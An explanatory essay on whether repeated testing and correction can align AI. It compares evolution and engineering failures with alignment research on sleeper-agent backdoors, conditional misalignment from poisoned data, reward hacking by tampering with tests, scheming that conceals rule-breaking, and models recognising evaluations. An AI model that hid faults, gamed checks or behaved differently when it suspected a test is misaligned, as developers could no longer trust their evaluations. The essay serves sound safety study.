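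*Evolution Solved Alignment* disputes that evolution failed to align humans with reproduction. Humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than ten thousand to one, and the essay argues that this matters more than what people think or want. If intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, we should expect to find ruins left by extinct species of intelligent dinosaurs or elephants, but nobody has found any.

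This shows that a mind with the wrong goal can still do very well by the original measure, which counts against treating inner misalignment as certain disaster. The missing ruins are weaker evidence because, as far as anyone knows, only one species has ever developed advanced technology. A single trial without a failure is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. The essay also concedes that we would not be here to discuss it if our own species had failed in this way.

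Commenters objected that the essay uses the wrong measure of success. Selection promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and people do not try to make their own genes more common, even when they know how. The essay's author replied that humans are a success on any reasonable measure. Part of this dispute has no answer, because natural selection has no intentions. AI developers do, and they would not be satisfied with a system that scored well in training but had different goals, if it later gained the power to pursue them.

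Readers also discussed whether the mismatch will correct itself. Some expected people who want many children to gradually replace those who don't. One reader replied that this would take at least a handful of generations, while technology and culture change much faster.

A separate objection is that natural selection and training work on different things. Selection acts on genes, and the human genome is far too small to specify the connections in a brain. Instead, the genome builds a brain that learns, along with drives such as hunger and pain to guide the learning. A person's values then depend on decades of experience that selection does not control in detail. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that this makes evolution a bad model for AI, because training repeatedly adjusts the network itself in response to its output.

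I think this is a good reason to expect training to control a system much more closely than natural selection controlled us. But training still adjusts a network based on its output, and two networks with different aims can produce the same output in every situation that arises in training. So closer control brings a system's aims nearer to the ones we intend, but it doesn't show that they match.

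### Domestication instead of natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2023 paper that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection. They vary, companies copy the successful ones, and later models inherit features from earlier ones, so they meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish and power-seeking AI.

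Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same three conditions. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones breed. In their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which AI systems to build, copy and discard, the systems are domesticated, and competition between companies will favour whatever customers and regulators demand. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution. Companies borrow ideas from one another, and engineers make large changes on purpose because they can partly predict the effects.

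They do not claim that domestication guarantees safety, since some breeders want fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they escaped human control and copied themselves in competition with one another. They compare this to animals going feral.

Their case is weaker on deception. A system that already cared about its own survival, and understood how developers choose between models, might hide that concern to avoid being discarded. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain, and that hidden selfishness building up over many generations would probably alert the designers. The first point is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't help a developer whose model acquired the wrong aims in some other way. The second depends on designers noticing. Boudry and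 Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and mention that breeders, who knew nothing about DNA, often ended up with poisonous potatoes. Breeders could throw the potatoes away and plant others. Like breeders, AI developers often select for visible behaviour without understanding what produces it, so a model that hides problems is a danger.

### Search with a reliable score

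Engineers have far fewer tries than natural selection, but they can reason about each one. In the citrate case, the bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. The crucial mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, putting a copy of the gene under the control of a switch that works when oxygen is present. The population took about 15 years to reach this mutation, whereas a genetic engineer who knew about the gene could try attaching a suitable switch on the first day.

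AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines the two methods to evolve computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. Language models propose changes to the code, the scoring program tests the results, and the system keeps promising candidates to change further. The language models have learned a great deal about how programs work, so the variation is not blind, but nobody has to understand a change before testing it.

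AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, based on work by Volker Strassen in 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also improved the rule Google uses to assign jobs to its computers. Google says this recovers an average of 0.7 percent of its computing resources worldwide.

These problems suit an evolutionary search unusually well. A computer can check a matrix formula in moments, and a wrong formula harms nobody, so the system can discard almost everything it tries. But the score has to be right. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems later in 2025 and found that it sometimes earned high scores by exploiting loopholes in the scoring program instead of solving the problem. They could inspect the answer, see the trick and write a stricter program. Developers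 searching for an aligned superintelligence in the same way would need a scoring program that could distinguish alignment from a good imitation of it, and a safe way to run the candidates that fail.

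## Engineering fields with many tries and with one

Engineers get more tries in some fields than in others. Airlines fly a few dozen types of jet tens of millions of times a year. NASA built a single James Webb Space Telescope and sent it where no astronaut could repair it. But the number of tries cannot be all that matters, because the telescope worked, and some products with millions of users did harm for decades.

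### How airliners became safe

Airline passengers today are about 39 times less likely to die on a flight than in the early 1970s. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's worldwide figures of one death per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk has halved about once a decade. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025.

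Much of this improvement came from investigating crashes. Investigators recover the flight recorders, which store the aircraft's movements and the crew's voices, and work out what happened. Under international rules, investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and the country that designed the aircraft takes part. The investigators recommend changes, and regulators can order every airline that flies the type to make them, so one crash can lead to repairs on thousands of aircraft.

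The British Comet, the first jet airliner, shows why it is important to find the cause of a failure. One broke up near Elba in January 1954. Flights resumed in March, although investigators did not know the cause, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples. Engineers then put a complete Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate thousands of flights. Each flight weakened the metal slightly, until the fuselage tore open at the corner of an opening.

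The manufacturer had tested for this kind of fatigue before the crashes, but on a piece of fuselage that it had subjected to unusually high pressure in an earlier test. The high pressure, which looked like extra caution, had made the metal around the openings more resistant to fatigue, so the test piece lasted much longer than the aircraft in service. Later Comets had a thicker skin and rounder windows.

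Newer jet designs have better safety records. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* puts the 2025 rate for the latest generation of jets at 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, about a third of the rate for the generation before. Part of the gap may come from who flies the older aircraft and where. Barnett and Reig Torra found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the countries with the weakest safety records as in those with the strongest, and Barnett credits training and regulators as well as better equipment.

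The lessons also came from accidents that killed many people. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 645 fatal accidents since 1959, with more than 30,000 deaths on board. The lessons are not always learned promptly. IATA is concerned that slow investigations are holding back improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Boeing's tables omit the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because an international group had classed the cause as unknown or undetermined.

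### First launches of new rockets

SpaceX launched its first rocket, the Falcon 1, in March 2006. A corroded nut let fuel leak, the engine caught fire, and the rocket fell into the sea. A year later a second Falcon 1 climbed much higher, but fuel sloshing in the upper stage set it rolling until the engine cut out.

In August 2008, the lower stage of SpaceX's third Falcon 1 rocket hit the upper stage just after they separated. The rocket had a new engine that kept pushing very slightly after shutdown. Engineers had missed this in ground tests because air pressure hid it, but at the edge of space the push was enough to cause a collision. They lengthened the pause before separation and launched again eight weeks later, and the fourth Falcon 1 reached orbit. Musk has since said that another failure would have ended the company.

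New rockets often fail on their first launch. Slingshot Aerospace's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* reports 18 failures in 40 first flights of rockets introduced since 2010, 7 in 26 second flights, and only 3 in 43 third to fifth flights. The count is strict enough to class Falcon 9's fourth flight as a failure, although the rocket delivered its main cargo to the International Space Station and lost only a small satellite.

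The fall in failures overstates how much the engineers learned, because some companies gave up after an early failure and never made a third flight. Only 12 of the rockets had flown five times, and four of those had failed on their first flight, compared with about half of the rest. Some of the improvement therefore comes from weaker projects dropping out, although some of the rockets with fewer flights were too new to have flown five times.

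A rocket's failure rate depends heavily on how new the rocket is and who builds it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, compared newcomers with experienced developers in its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005). *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) used a broader definition of a new rocket that includes substantial changes to an old one, such as a different engine or upper stage. The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006) gives the rate for all launches.

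| Developer and rocket | Period | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers with a new rocket (FAA) | 1980–2002 | 8 of 11 | 73 percent |
| Experienced developers with a new rocket (FAA) | 1980–2002 | 5 of 18 | 28 percent |
| Experienced developers with a new or substantially changed rocket, first two flights (Cross and Vesely) | 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 | 10 percent |
| All launches (The Space Review) | 1980–2006 | About 150 of 2,500 | 6 percent |

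These figures are a rough measure of transfer. Developers who had succeeded with one rocket failed much less often with the next, and less often still if the two rockets were similar. The exact rates are uncertain. Five failures in 18 are compatible with a true rate of about 10 to 53 percent, and the Space Review, which counts any failure to deliver the payload properly, gives 33 percent for the same group. The groups also differ in more than experience, since a company with poor engineers is less likely to become experienced.

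Standard calculations tend to miss much of this early risk. Engineers usually estimate a rocket's reliability by combining the failure rates of its parts, but the result describes a mature rocket whose early faults have already been found. Cross and Vesely point out that this method leaves out or underestimates design errors, poor quality control and assembly mistakes. Using the flight record instead, they estimated that a hypothetical new rocket with two stages and seven engines and boosters would have about a 1 in 7 chance of failing on its first flight. After ten flights without a failure, the estimate fell to 1 in 75.

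They also considered how far preparation on the ground could replace those ten flights. Using engines and other parts that had worked on earlier rockets lowered the first-flight risk in their example from about 13 to 9 percent. Their method assumes, without observational evidence, that a programme that found and corrected every hidden fault before launch could replace all ten flights. They add that a rocket with new technology may fail in ways no earlier rocket has.

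First-launch success rates partly reflect how hard the developer tried to avoid a failure. If a launch costs less than another two years of testing and nobody is on board, launching early may be the cheapest way to learn. NASA could not do that with the space shuttle, which carried two astronauts on its first flight into space in 1981. That flight succeeded, but one success is weak evidence that a vehicle is safe. *Challenger* broke up on the shuttle's 25th mission, after earlier flights had returned with damage to the same kind of seal whose failure caused the disaster.

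### Hubble and Webb

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and soon found that its pictures were blurred. The manufacturer had polished the main mirror with great precision into the wrong shape, too flat at the edge by about two thousandths of a millimetre. The device it used to check the shape had a lens 1.3 millimetres out of place. Two other devices had indicated the error, but the manufacturer dismissed their readings as less accurate. Nobody tested the complete telescope's focus on the ground.

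In December 1993 astronauts installed a new camera on Hubble and a set of small mirrors that cancelled the error for the other instruments. They could do this because the telescope orbits within reach of the shuttle and its designers had planned for repairs. The main mirror had also been made very precisely to the wrong shape, which let engineers calculate the exact correction. A simple test would have caught the fault, but without the shuttle it might have crippled the telescope permanently.

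The Webb telescope must stay extremely cold to observe faint infrared light, so NASA sent it 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no existing spacecraft could take a repair crew. Webb was also too large to fit in its rocket unless it was folded, so the telescope and its sunshield, which is the size of a tennis court, had to unfold in space. Shortly before launch, its lead systems engineer counted 344 single points of failure, parts with no backup whose failure could end or badly damage the mission. About four-fifths of them were involved in the unfolding. Young (2018), who chaired an independent review of the project, estimated that the unfolding had about 307, compared with 75 for the Mars landing of 2012.

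Even if each of the 344 single points of failure had a 99.9 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the mission would have had only a 71 percent chance of success. For a 95 percent chance, each would have to fail less than once in about 6,700 tries.

Engineers normally rehearse a satellite's operations in a vacuum chamber that imitates space, but no chamber could hold the whole unfolded telescope at the right temperatures. NASA's *Stress Tests* describes how engineers tested it in two halves instead. The mirrors and instruments went through a 100-day cold test in Houston, which crews kept running through a hurricane. They unfolded the sunshield in ordinary air, tested its parts under space-like conditions, and used computer models to predict how everything would work together.

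The tests revealed serious faults. Bolts fell out of the sunshield when engineers exposed it to the noise of a launch, and a loud crack during a vibration test led them to add dampers to the structure. Young's board worried that similar faults remained unnoticed in hardware that had already passed inspection, and asked for an audit of drawings and procedures. NASA agreed and brought in engineers from outside the project to look for such faults.

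GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported in *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) that Webb cost about $9.7 billion, 95 percent more than the budget set in 2009, and that integration and testing had taken about ten years. By the launch in December 2021, the delay had reached 90 months, according to GAO's *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes* (2021). The review board estimated that one 29-month delay cost about $1 billion, according to Spaceflight Now's *Webb's launch delayed to 2021*. The board blamed simple human errors for 18 months of delay and $600 million, The Space Review reported.

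The 2009 budget was already for a telescope nobody could repair, so its doubling reflects how badly the planners underestimated that job, plus the cost of the mistakes, rather than the cost of doing without a retry. Calculating that cost would require comparing Webb with an equally capable telescope that astronauts could service, which nobody has built. NASA kept delaying the launch when tests found faults, and Congress kept paying, even after the cost passed the $8 billion limit it had set in 2011.

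Besides trying to prevent faults, NASA's Webb team wrote and practised 207 contingency plans for problems during launch, unfolding and operation. Some remaining risks could have ended the mission, though NASA thought them unlikely. Webb then unfolded without a serious fault.

### Rehearsing the moon landing

The first crewed moon landing was a critical try for the two men in the lander. If its engine had failed to lift them off the surface, nobody could have rescued them. NASA prepared with a series of flights that each added a few new steps.

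| Mission | Date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 4 and 6 | November 1967 and April 1968 | The Saturn V moon rocket, without a crew |
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | A crew in the main spacecraft, orbiting the Earth |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | A crew orbiting the moon |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | A crew flying the lander in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | The lander's descent to about 15 kilometres above the moon |
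| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | The landing |

Robotic probes had also landed and shown that the ground was firm enough to land on. By July 1969, the main steps no crew had tried were the final descent, the work on the surface and the take-off. The earlier flights had exposed faults that would have endangered a landing. During Apollo 6, the rocket shook violently and two of its engines shut down early. Engineers corrected both problems before anyone flew on a Saturn V.

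Simulations on the ground helped too. Shortly before the mission, instructors set off a computer alarm in a practice landing, and the flight controllers called it off when they could have continued. The controllers then worked out which alarms were safe to ignore. When similar alarms went off during Apollo 11's real descent, they quickly told the crew to continue.

Apollo 11 was not a critical try for the programme, however. NASA had more rockets and landers, and could have tried again after a failed landing if politicians had allowed it. The preparation was also dangerous. Three astronauts died in a fire during a launch-pad rehearsal in January 1967. The case shows that people can get a hard and dangerous step right the first time if they can practise almost every part of it beforehand.

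### Lost on the way to Mars and on its surface

NASA's $813 million Mars Observer was three days from entering orbit around Mars in August 1993 when controllers permanently lost contact with it. Its transmitter was off, as planned, so investigators had no data from the last moments and could only name the most likely cause. They thought small amounts of oxidiser had leaked past valves during the eleven-month flight and collected in the pipes. When the spacecraft pressurised its tanks for the arrival, the oxidiser probably met the fuel, reacted and burst a pipe.

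Engineers could test the valves in a vacuum chamber, but *Irretrievability*, which uses the case as a warning about AI, points out that such a test would not have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness. The investigators also blamed NASA for relying too heavily on parts and procedures from Earth-orbiting satellites. The parts had a good record on those satellites, but their missions were very different. NASA then built a replacement, Mars Global Surveyor, which carried copies of most of the lost instruments and reached Mars in 1997.

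Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, shows that the ability to correct errors can also introduce them. Its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to make the ageing batteries last longer, but it accidentally overwrote the data the lander used to point its antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. Viking 1 had been built to last 90 days and had worked for more than six years, so the mission had already achieved most of its value, but the same mistake in the first week would also have been impossible to correct.

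NASA had a similar loss 24 years later. A faulty software update to Mars Global Surveyor went unnoticed for months, and in November 2006 it left the spacecraft with one battery facing the sun and its antenna pointing the wrong way. The battery overheated, and NASA lost the spacecraft, which had been built to replace the lost Mars Observer and had spent nine productive years at Mars. To guard against such errors, engineers can put the software that receives commands where no update can change it, or have the spacecraft return to a basic working mode if it receives no signal for several days. Neither measure would help if the damage happened within hours, as it did on Mars Global Surveyor.

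### When further tries come too late

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing and the FAA knew within days that the software was involved. They told pilots how to respond, and Boeing began work on a correction, but the aircraft kept flying. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after the same software had pushed its nose down, and 157 people died.

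Regulators then grounded the type until late 2020, and Boeing's statistics up to 2025 list no further fatal crash that destroyed a 737 MAX. Learning from failure eventually fixed the design, but too late for the passengers of the second flight. After the first crash, the failure was obvious, and the people responsible understood much of the cause. They could have grounded the fleet at once, but they judged the plane safe enough to fly while they worked on the repair.

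The harm from leaded petrol was much harder to see. American companies began selling it in 1923, after adding a lead compound that made engines run more smoothly. The next year, workers who made the compound became delirious and several died, so the companies suspended sales. A government committee examined about 250 men, including drivers and garage workers who had used leaded petrol, and found no clear cases of poisoning. In 1926 the committee concluded that there were no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer and wider use might give a different result and asked for more research, but the government did not follow up.

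The committee had looked for obvious illness in adult men over a short period. The greatest harm was to children, whose brains are more sensitive to lead, and it appeared as slightly lower test scores across whole populations, which no doctor could have seen in a single patient. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Refiners could change the fuel quickly once governments required it, but nobody could undo the damage to people who had grown up with it.

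American scientists expected the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test of March 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had assumed that the more common one would contribute almost nothing, but it produced extra fuel under the intense radiation of the explosion. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

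Bravo was a test, so even a test thought to be safe can prove dangerous if its designers misjudge how large a failure could be. The scientists recovered quickly and fired another bomb at the same site within four weeks. It yielded 11 megatons, when the original forecast had been about 4. The islanders had no comparable recovery, and several of their communities had to leave home.

### What separated success from failure

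The table compares the cases by the four quantities that govern trial and error.

| Case | Further tries | Could people repair the damage? | When did they see the fault? | How close were the tests to real use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Many | The design, but not the deaths | Usually at once | Close, with exceptions such as the Comet |
| Falcon 1 | Few, limited by money | Yes | At once | Close, except for air pressure |
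| Hubble | None for the mirror | Yes, in orbit | After launch, though earlier tests had shown it | No test of the whole telescope |
| Webb | None | Only some faults | Mostly before launch | Close for the parts, less so for the whole |
| Apollo 11 | None for the crew | Only some faults | Mostly on earlier flights | Close until the final descent |
| Mars Observer | None for the spacecraft | No | Never directly | Too short to show a slow leak |
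| Viking 1 | None for the spacecraft | No | When contact ended | The update's effect on the antenna went unnoticed |
| 737 MAX | Many | The design, but not the deaths | After the first crash | Underestimated how the fault would affect pilots |
| Leaded petrol | Many | Only by stopping further harm | After decades | Too short, and on adults |
| Castle Bravo | Several | Not for the people affected | At once | Earlier evidence missed a key reaction |

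Webb and Apollo 11 had to work on the first try, and both did. In each case engineers understood the machine well enough to list the parts and steps that could fail, and they could test or practise most of them under realistic conditions. They also delayed when a test went badly, and could still intervene in some ways during the mission. In most of the failures, someone had assumed that a difference between the tests and real use did not matter. With Hubble and the 737 MAX, people already had warning of the problem but did not act on it in time.

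However, people remember these cases because of how they ended. Nobody has collected all the projects that prepared as thoroughly as Webb and counted how many worked. The people who built Mars Observer were also careful, and if their valves had held, their preparation might now look like a model for others. The launch statistics are better evidence because they include the rockets everyone has forgotten. They suggest that experienced developers with a truly new design fail about a quarter to a third of the time on the first flight, when they can recover from a failure.

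The engineers also knew most of the physics in advance. Even at Castle Bravo, where the designers were wrong about one important reaction, they had a good theory of the bomb. The Webb team could list its single points of failure because engineers had chosen every part and knew what it was for. Developers of language models cannot make such a list, so they would find it harder to copy Webb and Apollo, however much they spent.

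Unlike the machines in the table, some cars have recognised a test and behaved differently because of it. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect the conditions of an official emissions test and to reduce their pollution only then. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars had passed their official tests for years before researchers at West Virginia University fitted measuring equipment to a few of them and drove them on ordinary roads. This worked because the software did not detect that the cars were being tested, and because a polluting car does no irreparable harm while researchers find out what is wrong with it.

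## Experiments on whether repeated correction removes faults or hides them

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to pass emissions tests. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks AI developers could get a similar result unintentionally by correcting the faults they notice. His essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that humanity probably survives if developers can see what is wrong with their systems and keep fixing it, so people who worry about extinction should study how this process fails. Two well-known ways are a sudden jump in capability and an AI system that deliberately deceives its developers, but most of the essay is about more ordinary ones.

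### How correction could hide a fault

In his first example, a software executive worried about errors pays developers for changes that reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers could earn the money by repairing the software, but stopping it from reporting errors is easier. Customers have as much trouble as before, and nobody fixes the errors because nobody sees them any more.

Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same weakness. Training removes some faults, but it doesn't penalise those that people regularly overlook, and it will reinforce any of these that make an answer look better. This can happen without the model being clever or having any intent to deceive.

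An obvious objection is that companies routinely reward employees for hiding problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that hidden problems are often discovered only after a disaster, and that it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology. The reply is fair, but it also implies that people have usually discovered hidden problems through failures they survived.

In another example, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works, its owner publishes the plans, and people later discover that it is easy to turn into a bomb. The model would have pointed this out if the owner had asked, but running the generator as a power source would not have given the owner a reason to ask.

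The owner could ask an AI system which questions to ask, but would then have to judge the answers. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is mixing dung, charcoal and sulphur. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the mixing is a ceremony that lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell who is right, and he would have to mix explosives in his own yard to find out by experiment.

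Some goals are also hard to measure. Wentworth borrows an example from Paul Christiano in which someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different arguments until one works. Trial and error helps much less in finding out whether voting for Alice would bring about the society Bob wants. Similarly, a police force can learn to reduce reported crime without reducing actual crime, and it cannot tell the difference from its own figures.

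These examples show how correction could go wrong, but not how often it does. Researchers can test part of the argument. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of ordinary conversations and 10 percent of conversations about fishing, and its developers check and correct only the ordinary ones until they find no misbehaviour. If the rate in fishing conversations also drops, say to 1 percent, the correction has removed most of the hidden fault. If the rate stays at 10 percent, the correction has not affected the hidden fault, and if it rises to 30 percent, the correction has made it worse.

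Researchers have to know where a hidden fault is to measure it, so they often start by planting one. Such experiments can show whether a correction also works in situations that developers are not checking, but not how many hidden faults an ordinary model has.

### Planted faults

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in their input. They then gave the models standard safety training, including examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and practice on inputs chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The triggered behaviour could survive all of this training. This was important evidence that safety training can fail to remove a fault, although the researchers had deliberately trained this one into the models.

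*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a model can accidentally acquire a fault that appears only when a trigger is present. It built on *emergent misalignment*, discovered the year before. In that earlier work, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

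Other researchers had proposed several corrections, including mixing good examples in with the bad ones and training the model on good examples afterwards. Another, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour a reasonable response, in the hope that the model won't learn it as a general habit.

Dubiński and colleagues asked the corrected models standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, then repeated them with a reminder of the bad training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. For models trained on insecure code, the reminder was a request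 to answer inside a piece of Python code.

| Bad training data | Correction | Standard questions | Questions with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes (GPT-4o) | 80 percent harmless recipes mixed in | 0 percent misaligned | Up to 8.7 percent, depending on the question |
| Insecure code (GPT-4o) | 80 percent good conversations mixed in | Below 0.4 percent misaligned | 22.3 percent |
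| Insecure code (GPT-4o) | 10,000 good conversations afterwards | Close to 0 percent misaligned | 0.41 percent |
| Answers that fit Hitler's biography (GPT-4.1) | Inoculation prompting | At most 1 percent claimed to be Hitler, in seven of ten models | Nearly 100 percent |

All four corrections looked successful on the standard questions, but each left some of the hidden fault behind, and the amount varied greatly. Training on good conversations afterwards reduced it to less than half a percent, so a developer who tested that model only with standard questions would have been slightly wrong about it.

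In the Hitler experiment, the hidden fault got worse. Without inoculation, the models claimed to be Hitler in 31 percent of answers. The inoculated models almost never did so until the researchers repeated the instruction used in training, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Other instructions could trigger the same response, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied widely between training runs. When the researchers inoculated with a different instruction, only very similar wordings brought the behaviour back.

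Two changes to the training made inoculation work better. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, repeating the inoculation instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time instead of 21.6 percent. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way. With DeepSeek-V3.1, a change that included adding step-by-step reasoning to the training data cut the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent.

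Dubiński and colleagues ran small experiments in which models learned from fixed examples, and they did not test reinforcement learning. They knew which reminders to try because they had chosen the bad data. A developer who doesn't know which few of millions of training examples were bad is unlikely to think of testing the model with questions about fishing trips.

### One fault that spread into others

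In a November 2025 Anthropic study that came closer to commercial training, MacDiarmid and colleagues examined *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might tamper with the tests that check it. Models that learned to reward hack in Anthropic's training environments also became misaligned in other ways.

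The researchers tried to correct these models with human feedback on chat-like conversations. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the original misalignment remained in tests where the model worked as an *agent*, using tools to carry out a task over many steps.

Inoculation prompting worked better here. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the models during reinforcement learning that reward hacking was acceptable, and this reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. The models could still learn to cheat but were less likely to generalise from cheating to worse behaviour. When the researchers instead inserted the instruction into finished transcripts and trained on those, the misalignment still spread. Anthropic began using inoculation prompting to train its Claude models.

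This fits Wentworth's advice to deal with causes instead of symptoms, since the successful correction changed what the models learned from cheating. The correction still left 10 to 25 percent of the misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues ran their tests without the inoculation instruction, so they didn't measure what a similar instruction might bring back.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising bad reasoning could make it less visible, so a developer who corrects the reasoning as well as the answers may lose a way of detecting faults.

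### When a model recognises a test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train away *scheming*, in which a model appears aligned while it pursues some other goal. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to read rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that on tests that differed from the training, covert actions, such as breaking a rule and concealing it, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. A few serious failures remained.

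The trained models were also more often aware of being tested, which complicates the result. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how to study the minds of language models, cites evidence that models can take fewer covert actions when they reason explicitly about being in a test, and that removing this reasoning can raise the number again.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) therefore suggests that awareness may explain part of the improvement. If it explained all of it, and o3's underlying tendencies had not changed, awareness would have had to prevent about 97 percent of the covert actions o3 took before training. A partial explanation is much easier to believe, but it still means that the models might behave worse in use than in the tests.

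The UK's AI Security Institute, in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), distinguishes unprompted test awareness, where a model mentions a test without being asked, from prompted test awareness, where a model can tell tests from real use when asked. Making tests more like real use can remove some clues but perhaps not all of them. Many of the Institute's tests involve high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI models, so the task itself could be a clue.

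A model may also detect that it is being tested without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for internal signs of this in one of its models. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that the signs appeared in about 26 percent of problems from a standard programming test and 16 percent of a test for destructive coding, but in fewer than 1 percent of real conversations.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, made a similar comparison in six open-weight models. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference between the model's internal responses to the two kinds of prompt as a scale from "test" to "real use", on which they could place other prompts.

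At the most informative layer of every model, the scale placed a real conversation closer to "real use" than a test question more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 94 percent of their answers gave no sign that they had noticed the test. The prompts that looked most like tests on the internal scale also weren't reliably the ones that led a model to mention a test. A developer who only reads a model's output would therefore miss much of its awareness of being tested.

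The scale may partly measure subject and style, which differ between test questions and real conversations. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed some models' internal numbers towards the "test" end, those models talked more about being tested, so the scale had at least some connection with what they wrote.

They also checked one family of models at several stages of training. The distinction was already present after the first stage, when the models had only learned to predict text, and it became clearer after the first round of training on example answers. Over all of training, the share of answers with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9 to 6.1 percent in the larger model. Correction may therefore strengthen an ability that the models already had.

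A model's awareness of being tested is difficult to measure because "awareness" covers several things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that they hardly agreed, so a model could do well on one measure and badly on another. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one advanced model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were not reliable.

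How much this distorts a test depends on how suspicion changes the model's behavior. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks in simulated robot control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. If the model suspected a test in a fifth of episodes and suspicion caused the whole difference, the measured unsafe rate would be 36 percent, compared with 39 percent without suspicion.

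That would be a small distortion, and the suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse, then did what the operator had asked anyway. Such models give developers useful information even when they recognise the test, unlike a model that wanted to hide its aims and could reliably recognise tests.

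### Automated researchers and ten known faults

Developers may be able to correct faults much faster if AI agents do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this task to agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten well-studied faults, including deception, flattery, made-up facts, power seeking and reward hacking, and picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve on each.

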